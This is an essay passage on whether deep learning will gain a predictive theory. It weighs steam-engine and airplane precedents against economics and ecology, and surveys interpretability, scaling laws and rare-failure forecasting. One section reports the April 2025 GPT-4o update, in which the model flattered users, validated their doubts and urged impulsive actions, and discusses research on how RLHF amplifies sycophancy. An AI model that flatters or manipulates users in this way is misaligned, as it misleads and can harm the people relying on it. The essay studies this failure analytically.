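# Choosing a reference class for deep learning: engineered artifacts or complex-systems sciences

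## Reference classes and the disagreement about deep learning

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, on data. Engineers found most of its methods by trial and error. They still have no general theory for predicting what a network will learn or how it will behave in situations unlike its training. Researchers disagree about whether such a theory will come, and many argue from precedent. Some compare deep learning with the steam engine, which ran long before physicists could explain it. Others compare it with economics or ecology, where long study has produced little that predicts new cases reliably. Choosing between these precedents raises an old problem in probability theory, that of deciding which past cases should count as similar to a new one.

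### How a network learns, and what that leaves unknown

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. An engineer chooses the architecture, meaning how many neurons there are and how they connect. The architecture determines a family of functions the network can compute, and a particular setting of the weights picks out one of them.

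Training is the search for a good setting. It needs examples with known answers, such as a picture and the name of the animal in it, or (for a language model) a stretch of text and the word that comes next. It also needs a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the right ones. A common choice is the squared difference between the two. The weights usually start at random values. The computer then calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and it shifts each weight a little in the opposite direction. In symbols, one step is

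θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ is the full list of weights, t counts the steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A very simple network has one weight, w, and outputs w times its input. Suppose its only training example has input 2 and correct output 6. If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2 and the squared loss is 16. The gradient of the loss is −16, so a step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises w to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 5.76. A second step raises w to 2.28 and lowers the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w ever closer to 3. Large language models learn by a more elaborate version of the same procedure, applied to billions of weights. Afterwards, engineers test the network on examples they kept out of training. If it does badly, they change settings such as the learning rate and train again. The trained model is the architecture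 together with its final weights.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. Researchers also have the equation that drives the process, which scientists who study many other complex systems must infer from observation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines in an ordinary course. But understanding the code does not explain the final weights to them, because the code specifies only how to search for a function, and much of the function that the search finds comes from the data.

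Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. One such task is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. There, 8 + 6 gives 2 because the count starts again after 12. One way to do it is to treat each number as an angle, add the angles and read off where the hand ends up. Earlier work had found networks that do this. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that other networks trained on the task learned a qualitatively different method, and that some learned more complex ones still. Varying the width of the network and the strength of its attention (the component that lets a network combine information from different parts of its input) produced a sharp switch between the two main methods. Researchers had to examine the trained model to find out which method a given network used.

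In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of ignorance. Prediction opacity is not knowing which patterns in the world the finished function encodes. Learning opacity is not understanding how the weights evolved during training, or why training produces phenomena like grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to get new examples right long after it has fitted its training examples. Designers have full access to the training process and are still puzzled by it. Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to the complexity of this process. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, each update alters the conditions for the next, and the whole process depends on the training data. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn.

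Simon and colleagues also name complexity as the main obstacle, but they expect to find simple regularities underneath it. Both groups would probably accept the assessment in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that networks are in principle open to exact analysis, while deep learning has relatively few theories that extrapolate reliably to distant conditions. They disagree about what will happen next.

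### Forecasting from similar cases

One way to make such a forecast is to study the case itself, including its plans and obstacles, and imagine how things will unfold. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators called this the inside view. The other way, the outside view, is to set the details aside and look at how similar cases turned out.

Kahneman liked to illustrate the difference with a failure of his own, which Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Kahneman was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent of them had given up, and that none of the others that came to mind had finished in under seven years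 or taken more than ten. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and the curriculum was hardly used.

The earlier teams formed a reference class, which is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to help forecast it. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome, here the 40 percent that failed. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman also called the seven to ten years a base rate, and conceded that one expert's recollections were hardly a scientific survey.

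Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new case.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class from credible data.
3. Place the new case in the distribution, to arrive at its most likely outcome.

The procedure pulls the forecaster's first guess towards the average of the class and widens the range of outcomes they take seriously. The case for it rests on a long record of bad inside views. Flyvbjerg reports that cost forecasts for rail projects missed by 44.7 percent on average, and that those for transport projects had grown no more accurate in 70 years. The errors ran in one direction and did not shrink as methods improved. Poor data alone should not produce that pattern, which points to optimism or deliberate understatement.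 Either could plausibly affect researchers who predict the success of their own field.

For deep learning, the outcome to forecast is the arrival of a predictive theory, meaning a compact set of principles that gives correct quantitative forecasts for cases it wasn't fitted to. The forecaster would collect devices or fields that once lacked such a theory, count how many acquired one and after how long, and then judge where deep learning falls among them. Deciding which devices or fields to collect is the hard part. Kahneman's expert had an obvious class to use, but Flyvbjerg warns that the choice gets harder when precedents are scarce, such as when a technology is new and unfamiliar. The outside view can also miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the historical record.

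### The reference class problem

The difficulty is much older than project management. The English logician John Venn described it, now called the reference class problem, in the nineteenth century, using an invented man called John Smith. If John Smith is fifty, and eight in ten men of that age live eleven more years, then his age suggests an eight in ten chance that he will reach sixty-one. But he also has tuberculosis and comes from a northern climate. He belongs to as many classes as he has attributes, these classes have different death rates, and nothing about him marks one of them as the right class to use.

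Venn thought the problem of choosing a reference class was mild when the classes nest, as Englishmen nest inside mankind and mankind inside the animals. Members of a wide class such as all animals resemble John Smith in so few respects that their death rate would mislead, while a very narrow class contains too few people to yield a stable rate. It is sensible to keep narrowing the class as long as the gain in resemblance outweighs the loss in numbers.

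That advice doesn't help when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. These figures don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go. Suppose they come from 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives, and that 50 people belong to both groups. Both statistics could hold whether all 50 suffered in Madeira or all 50 improved. Venn remarked that in practice we would go by the consumption, since the state of a man's lungs probably has more to do with his health than his birthplace does. That is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of what causes illness, which the two statistics don't provide.

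Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probability as a frequency in a long series of cases, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule resembles Venn's advice for nested classes, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has raised two main objections to it. First, reliability comes in degrees, and the rule does not specify how much is enough. Second, there may be more than one narrowest class. If good figures exist for Englishmen in Madeira and for consumptives in Madeira, but none for people who are both, the rule permits two contradictory answers. One could add that the answer would change whenever someone compiled a new table, even though nothing about John Smith had changed.

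Philosophers had usually treated the reference class problem as a defect of frequency theories like Reichenbach's. Hájek argued that it also affects versions of the main rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief or as a physical tendency. He held that other versions avoid the problem only by leaving unclear why probability should guide anyone's beliefs or actions.

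His own response was to split the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of John Smith's death really is. Hájek dissolves it by taking conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. Death has one probability given that someone is an Englishman in Madeira, and another given that someone is a consumptive in Madeira. These do not conflict, just as a train's speed relative to the platform does not conflict with its speed relative to another train, and there is no further, unconditional probability to discover. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains, which is to determine which of these probabilities John Smith should act on when deciding whether to board the ship.

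### Two classes for deep learning

Forecasts about deep learning face the second problem. One grouping places deep learning among engineered artifacts, such as the steam engine and the airplane. LeCun took this position in 2017 in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, arguing that artifacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. On this view, the present lack of a theory is normal for a young technology.

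The other grouping places deep learning with the complex-systems sciences, which in this report are mainly economics, ecology and neuroscience. A complex system has many interacting parts, and its collective behaviour is hard to derive from the individual parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, count today's AI models among such systems and compare studying them with meteorology, biology and psychology. Under this grouping, deep learning's lack of a general theory seems more likely to last.

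Deep learning fits both classes, because people built these networks and the networks have a vast number of interacting parts. It is like Venn's consumptive Englishman, who also belongs to two classes. The class that combines both attributes, machines whose abilities emerge from training rather than from design, is so new that it has almost no record to consult. Venn noted that an insurance office could sell policies to travellers using either table and come out right over many lives, provided that the mix of its customers stayed the same. A forecaster can't rely on averages in this way, because there is only one deep learning to forecast. The forecaster has to reason as Venn did about the lungs, and ask whether being built by people or having many interacting parts has more to do with whether a theory arrives.

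The choice of reference class changes how much understanding one should expect, and by when. Someone who reasons from engines and airplanes will see today's ignorance as temporary, and may expect engineers eventually to calculate how a model will behave in conditions it has never encountered. Someone who reasons from economics or ecology will expect regularities that hold in familiar conditions but fail without much warning outside them, and will hesitate over any plan that requires more than that. Kahneman's expert gave a range of years as well as a failure rate, and timing matters here even if the optimist is right, because a theory that arrives after decades of use comes too late for the models people relied on in the meantime.

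## Deciding what would count as understanding a trained model

A forecaster has to decide what a theory of deep learning would need to predict before counting how many past devices or fields acquired a predictive theory. People who disagree about the reference class often have different outcomes in mind. For example, one researcher might expect formulas for how the loss falls during training, while another doubts that anyone will be able to certify that a chatbot won't encourage a user to do something dangerous. Both could be right without either giving up their preferred precedent.

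### Four targets

People use "understanding" to mean at least four different achievements. Each can be tested by writing down a prediction before seeing the result.

1. Training dynamics and aggregate quantities, meaning how the weights and the loss change during training and where averages such as the test loss end up. The test is to predict the final loss of a network that nobody has trained yet.
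2. The internal mechanisms of a given model, meaning the steps by which this particular network gets from input to output. The test is to predict the numbers inside the network at each layer, and how the output will change when someone alters them.
3. The model's behaviour in new situations. The test is to predict its responses to inputs of a kind that the forecaster has never seen it handle.
4. Assurance about rare failures. The test is to state a limit on how often the model will fail in, say, a billion uses, and then to count.

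A theory that accounts for one aspect of a trained model may not account for another. For example, it could predict a network's average loss to three decimal places without predicting how the network will reply to a particular question.

The targets also have easier and harder versions. Engineers already forecast the loss of large models by fitting scaling laws to earlier training runs. These laws are formulas that relate loss to a model's size, data and computation. In a typical law, the loss is proportional to some power of the amount of data. If the power were −0.1, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about a fifth. Simon and colleagues propose the stricter test of working out the power in advance from measurements of the data, architecture and training method. They acknowledge that no existing framework can do this reliably across realistic settings.

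Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the internal features and circuits behind a model's behaviour, so its explanations have to match more than the model's outputs. Networks can learn clock addition by different methods, for example, and a description of any one method will give the right answer to 8 + 6 whichever method the network uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore separates two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

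Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property. Deleting that information must make the network worse at its task. Copying in the pattern from an input that has the property must make the network more likely to treat the current input as having it. The last two are predictions an experimenter can check directly. How precise the explanation must be depends on its purpose, since a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer a model.

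### What a theory of training would cover

Simon and colleagues forecast a theory of deep learning that deals mostly with aggregate quantities. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, and set seven requirements for it. It should be fundamental, starting from a basic description of training and eventually deriving any assumptions it borrows. It should be mathematical, and it should be predictive, making claims that simple, repeatable experiments can check. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the network's internal representations and the final weights in a single account. It should be intuitive, and it should be useful, for example by sparing engineers much of their trial and error and by giving safety work a rigorous foundation. Finally, it should be humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working. They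 expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

Simon and colleagues say the "comprehensive" theory would not explain everything inside a model. They compare such an explanation to a map at full resolution, which would be as large as the world and of little use. Statistical mechanics similarly succeeded by describing summary quantities instead of the motion of every particle.

Some researchers divide the study of deep learning into three levels, with learning mechanics as its physics, mechanistic interpretability as its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals as its psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, with the biology connecting the other two. They also roughly compare these levels to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for any computing system: the physical implementation, the algorithm and what the system computes. The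 comparison is loose because learning mechanics describes how a machine came to be, while Marr's levels describe a finished machine at work.

In April 2026 LawrenceC posted *Quick Paper Review* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The review objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, let alone a tool for auditing one. LawrenceC argues that even if learning mechanics fulfilled its supporters' hopes, it would cover only some important aspects of deep learning and fall short of being a scientific theory of it.

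Simon and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning on its own, and they note how hard it would be to write down a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats. But they think it could still help interpretability researchers, who often assume, for instance, that a network stores each feature as a direction in its activations and uses only a few features at a time. A theory of training might show when such assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues hope it will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology. That comparison also supports the objection, because evolution explains a great deal about why animals have the organs they have, but anatomists still have to dissect animals to learn how they are built.

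One commenter under the review liked the comparison with physics, biology and psychology, and asked whether there will be a theory of biology or a formal theory of psychology. The question matters for the choice of reference class because, in the optimists' own comparison, only the study of training resembles physics. The study of mechanisms and behaviour resembles biology and psychology, which are much closer to the pessimists' examples.

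### Whether people could follow the mechanisms

Anyone who hopes to explain a network's mechanisms has to assume that people could understand the explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this assumption explicit. They describe two overlapping sets of concepts, those the machine uses and those its human interpreter has. Some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts may become clear with effort or a good translation. Others, which they call alien concepts, might remain incomprehensible however well someone explained them. If a model's important behaviour depended on many alien concepts, interpretability would largely fail.

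The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, in its strong form, is the conjecture that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind. In its weak form, it is the conjecture that they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have not yet defined which intelligences are of the relevant kind. They draw an analogy with computing, where a universal Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) can simulate every other Turing machine. Human beings might similarly be able to follow the workings of any mind in the same class, given enough time and aids such as external memory.

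Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for the principle, but invite others to formalise it and then prove or refute it. Results on tasks like clock addition give it little support, because people had the concept of an angle before they looked inside those networks. A harder test would use a task that models do well and people cannot explain.

Even if the principle is true, it may not be enough for a forecaster. The weak form would allow a good deal of science and debugging, but it would not give assurance about rare failures, because a dangerous behaviour could depend on the part that nobody understands. Neither form limits how long understanding could take, so people may need longer than the model's working life to grasp something they could eventually understand.

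### Predicting and explaining

Testing every target by prediction is a problem because a good predictor can be a poor explanation. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs. People who study the box may want to predict its future outputs or learn how it works. Breiman described two cultures among them. The data modelling culture assumes a fairly simple process inside the box, estimates its parameters and checks the fit. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm, such as a neural network, that predicts new cases accurately.

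Breiman preferred the algorithmic culture. As a consultant, he had built a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict from measurements of a chemical compound whether it contained chlorine. It was right 95 percent of the time. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what the model for the data was.

But Breiman also thought that algorithmic models could yield reliable information about how inputs relate to outputs, and he warned that simple models could mislead. Several simple models may fit the same data equally well yet describe the process that produced it differently. Explanations of a network can mislead in the same way if researchers check them only against its outputs. Researchers can avoid this by examining the network's internal parts and altering them.

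Barak, in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, illustrates the difference with astronomy. Ptolemy's model put the Earth at the centre and had enough adjustable parts to predict the planets' positions well. Copernicus's first model was simpler and had the big picture right, but its predictions were less accurate, so anyone who needed next year's positions should have used Ptolemy's. But Kepler refined Copernicus's model, and Newton eventually explained it. In Barak's modern example, a doctor estimating a patient's risk of disease from genetic data wants the most accurate model available, however complicated, while a biologist choosing a few genes to study in the laboratory needs a simpler one.

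Deep learning grew out of the algorithmic culture, and its success has vindicated much of what Breiman wrote. Barak recounts that the statistician Bradley Efron first read Breiman as arguing against scientific insight, but later conceded that Breiman had been more prescient than he was. People who ask for a theory of deep learning want insight into something that engineers built for prediction. Barak strongly suspects that no full theory exists and expects different aspects of deep learning to need different perspectives. His view is compatible with success on some of the four targets.

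Prediction is still the better standard for judging a forecast, because people can check it and because a correct explanation should eventually predict cases that rival explanations get wrong. But Copernicus's example is a reason for patience with a mechanistic explanation that at first predicts less accurately than a crude extrapolation.

Researchers can now predict rare failures better than they can explain them. If a model fails once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the failure, while a billion queries will produce about a thousand failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that each query elicits the bad behaviour, even when the model behaves well in the sample they see. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the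 number of queries increases.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will succeed once in 100 attempts and the riskiest of 100,000 once in ten. Jones and colleagues found roughly this kind of regularity. They used 900 queries to forecast the success rate of the riskiest of 90,000, for requests such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value.

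The method requires no knowledge of why the model fails, but someone must define the failure beforehand, and it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. Its forecasts can also be off by a factor of ten, and some are off by more, which is far too inaccurate to provide assurance. Another commenter under LawrenceC's review drew a comparison with physics that suggests why this target may stay hard. Very different substances behave alike as gases, but the stress at which a piece of material fractures can depend on the details of that piece.

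### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI provides a concrete example for the four targets. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

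Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. In an early assessment afterwards, it attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

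A good theory of training dynamics would have let OpenAI calculate that shift in advance. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula of the right kind. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to score responses as those people would, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. Under idealised assumptions, a light dose of this training changes the share of replies that agree with a user's false belief by about

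β × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

where p is the share before training, r₁ is the average score of replies that agree, r₀ is the average score of replies that correct the user, and β measures how hard the training pushes. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, β is 0.2 and agreement scores one point higher, the share rises by about five percentage points. If the model starts out agreeing only 1 percent of the time, the rise is about 0.2 points. If corrections score higher, the share falls.

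Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement above correction when the user pushes a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them all. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then sampled several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest, as their analysis predicts. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as happens with thumbs-up ratings.

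This work came a year after the update and did not use OpenAI's reward signals, so for GPT-4o it is at most an explanation after the fact. The simple formula can also fail under heavier training, where a few replies with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of the change. Somebody also has to think of measuring agreement, because the same mathematics applies to any behaviour and doesn't indicate which ones to worry about.

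Knowledge of the mechanisms could have given a different kind of warning. A researcher comparing the model before and after the update might have found that an internal feature tracking the user's opinion had gained influence over the answers, and predicted which answers would change if someone weakened that feature. Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher who had hoped to find a success story here, notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that, as far as the public knows, this did not happen. People detected the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

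Predicting behaviour in new situations would have meant describing, before launch, how the model would respond to, say, a distressed user announcing a reckless plan. OpenAI had evaluated areas such as maths, coding and chat performance, but people were by then using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A forecast that agreement will rise by five points is not enough, because the extra agreement could concern trivia or somebody's decision to stop taking their medication.

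OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days, and an ordinary test designed for it would probably have caught it, so it was not a rare failure. Assurance about rare failures would have concerned the worst conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a seriously harmful reply to one user in a million would have reached 500 people every week. A trial with 10,000 users would most likely have included none of them, so it could not have ruled out such replies even if every participant had been delighted with the model.

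## The record of engineered artifacts

### The alchemy exchange

LeCun's argument from steam engines and airplanes began as a reply to an acceptance speech. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won a test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi gave the speech and said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, he was complaining that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood.

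LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He gave five examples of inventions that preceded their theories: the lens and the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He explained the pattern by arguing that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and have no reason to take up a complicated one until it matters in practice.

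That reason explains why a theory would come late, but not why one would come at all, since theorists can take up a problem and fail. The argument works better for LeCun's immediate purpose, which was to defend the field. Machine learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks often worked. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light, and said that criticising the field for its missing theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* defends searching there when the goal is to understand the terrain rather than find the keys, since it is sensible to start where it is easiest to see.

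In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi did not dispute the history, and he agreed that alchemical methods speed the field up. He wrote that the problem was pedagogy and that "math for math's sake won't help". He argued that researchers talked about entire models instead of small building blocks, so newcomers saw only magic. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people with good intuitions pass them on.

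LeCun later qualified the claim. In an abstract in the Institute for Advanced Study's workshop programme *Deep Learning* (2019), he wrote that aerodynamics "largely" followed the airplane. He also asked researchers to find an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning, and warned that general theories have limited practical implications. The histories of the steam engine and the airplane support both the qualification and the warning.

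### From Newcomen to Clausius

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Over the century, mine owners installed hundreds of these engines to pump out water. James Watt's later design was roughly twice as fuel-efficient. Engineers compared engines by the work they did per bushel of coal, but they couldn't work out from this how efficient an engine could be.

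In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot observed in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat* that steam engines already worked mines and drove ships, but that attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance". Nobody knew whether improvement had a limit, or whether alcohol vapour or air would work better than steam.

Carnot answered by imagining an engine stripped of its machinery. A cylinder of air goes through four stages:

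1. The air touches a hot body and expands, drawing in heat while its temperature stays constant.
2. The air, now isolated, keeps expanding and cools to the temperature of a cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it, and it gives up heat at that lower temperature.
4. The air, isolated again, undergoes further compression until it is as hot as it was at the start.

The air does more work while expanding than the piston does in compressing it, so the cycle yields work. Every stage can also run backwards, and the engine then uses work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose a better engine got more work from the same heat. Part of its output could drive Carnot's engine in reverse and return all the heat to the furnace, and the rest would be surplus work that could be produced forever with no net use of heat. Carnot rejected this as perpetual motion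 and concluded that no engine could beat the reversible one. The argument doesn't depend on what fills the cylinder, so the limit must be the same for air, steam and alcohol, and can depend only on the two temperatures.

Carnot then checked the conclusion against measurements. He calculated that 1,000 units of heat falling from 1°C to 0°C would produce 1.395 units of work with air and 1.290 with steam, which agree to within about 8 percent. For a one-degree fall near 78°C, he got 1.230 with alcohol and 1.212 with steam, which agree to within about 2 percent. A predictive theory should produce this kind of agreement between substances with very different properties, although Carnot considered the evidence thin and asked for new experiments.

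Carnot's theory also rested on the mistaken assumption, shared by most physicists of the time, that heat was an indestructible substance called caloric. He thought caloric drove an engine by falling from hot to cold, as falling water drives a wheel. That assumption allows a quantity of heat to yield more work than the energy it contains. Carnot estimated that a kilogram of carbon could do at most 3,920 units of work, which by modern conversion is about 30 percent more than the energy released by burning it.

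Carnot's analysis was "at first almost ignored and unread", according to *Carnot's contribution to thermodynamics* (Klein, 1974). When William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, revived it in 1849, James Joule had already shown that friction generates heat, which should be impossible if heat is conserved, as Carnot had assumed. Thomson saw the conflict but kept Carnot's assumption as the most probable basis available. Rudolf Clausius resolved the conflict the next year, narrowly ahead of Thomson, according to *W. J. M. Rankine and the Rise of Thermodynamics* (Hutchison, 2009). Clausius accepted that some of the heat turns into work, and replaced Carnot's assumption with a new axiom, in effect that heat does not pass from a cold body to a hot one unaided. Carnot's conclusion still held, because an engine more efficient than a reversible one could drive the reversible one backwards and break that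 axiom.

The lag was 112 years if we date the theory to Carnot, and 138 if we date it to Clausius. Engineers made steam engines much more efficient in the meantime. By Carnot's figures, the best pumping engines in Cornwall did about nine times as much work per kilogram of coal as an old engine at Chaillot in Paris.

### The Carnot limit, and what it changed

In its modern form the limit takes only a few lines to derive. An engine takes in heat Qh at temperature Th and gives up heat Qc at temperature Tc, and the difference between the two amounts of heat is the work, W. Temperatures are in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. For a reversible engine Qh/Th equals Qc/Tc. Clausius built the concept of entropy on this relation, as *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) describes. Dividing the work by the heat taken in gives the greatest possible efficiency:

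W/Qh = 1 − Tc/Th

An engine that uses steam at 373 K, the boiling point of water at ordinary pressure, and a condenser at 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, has a maximum efficiency of 1 − 300/373, or about 20 percent. Of every 1,000 joules that enter as heat, at most 196 can come out as work, and at least 804 must go into the condenser, however good the engine is.

The formula also shows where to look for improvement. Carnot described good high-pressure engines that ran between 160°C and 40°C, which gives a limit of about 28 percent. Burning coal can easily reach 1,000°C, and with cooling water at 10°C the limit would be 78 percent. Most of the possible gain therefore lay in using hotter gas. But steam at very high temperatures develops pressures that iron and steel could not contain. In 1824 Carnot had pointed out that an engine could avoid this problem by using air instead of steam,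 because fuel can burn directly in air and no boiler is needed.

*Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) traces what engineers did with these ideas. Once they could compare steam engines with an ideal one, they saw how inefficient the engines were, and from the middle of the century they searched harder for an engine that burned fuel inside the cylinder. Some understood only half of the theory. They thought the heat needed to boil water was wasted, so they built engines that ran on ether or ammonia, which boil more easily. Carnot had already shown that alcohol did not have the advantage claimed for it. Others heated air from outside the cylinder, but air conducts heat badly, and the iron weakened above about 700°C.

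Engineers still relied on trial and error after the theory was published. In 1876, 26 years after Clausius's paper, Nicolaus Otto produced an engine that matched its predecessor's power with a fifteenth of the cylinder volume. It succeeded because it compressed the fuel mixture before igniting it, but Otto thought it ran smoothly because layers of richer and leaner mixture cushioned the explosion. Manufacturers had sold tens of thousands of these engines by 1890. Rudolf Diesel, by contrast, started from the theory. He published a design for an engine based on Carnot's cycle in 1893, about 180 years after Newcomen's engine.

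### Why boilers went on bursting

The Carnot limit depends only on two temperatures, so nobody can use it to calculate when a given boiler will burst. That depends on things like the thickness of the boiler plate, corroded rivets and whether an attendant has tied down the safety valve. Two boilers at 373 K have the same limit of 20 percent even if one is about to explode. In terms of the four targets for trained models, Carnot could forecast an aggregate quantity, but steamboat passengers needed assurance about rare failures.

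Carnot's *Reflections* says that boilers "often burst and cause severe accidents", and ends by advising engineers that safety and durability should often come before saving fuel. Thermodynamics did not solve the problem. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. Boilers were growing larger and more complex, and users were raising the pressure to get more work out of them. Typical ratings rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. The society published its first Boiler Code, with rules for construction and limits on pressure, in 1914.

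People learned about boiler explosions mostly through experiments. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes experiments that the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran in the 1830s with federal money. One respected engineer had argued that water added to an overheated boiler would flash into explosive steam. The investigators tried it and found that the pressure fell. Steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. To test this, the investigators raised the pressure slowly in a boiler at an abandoned quarry, and it still exploded. A second group built machines to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

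The institute delivered its reports in 1836 and 1837, well before Clausius, and recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress at first ignored them. In 1838 it passed a law requiring inspections after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, killing well over a hundred people, but the law had almost no means of enforcement. Congress passed a stronger law in 1852. The research on bursting thus had its own experiments and proceeded independently of the theory of efficiency, but it also needed legislators to act on its findings.

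### From the Wright brothers to Prandtl

The Wright brothers first flew a powered airplane in December 1903. They had started with published tables of lift, including those of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, and found that the tables did not predict how their gliders behaved. In 1901 they built a small wind tunnel, measured the forces on many model wings, and designed from their own data.

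The theory that now explains lift was already taking shape. As Flying describes it, the trick is to treat the air around a wing as a straight flow with a circular flow added to it. Above the wing the two motions reinforce each other, and below it they partly cancel. The faster air above has lower pressure, so the wing experiences a net upward force. For each metre of wing the lift is

L = ρVΓ

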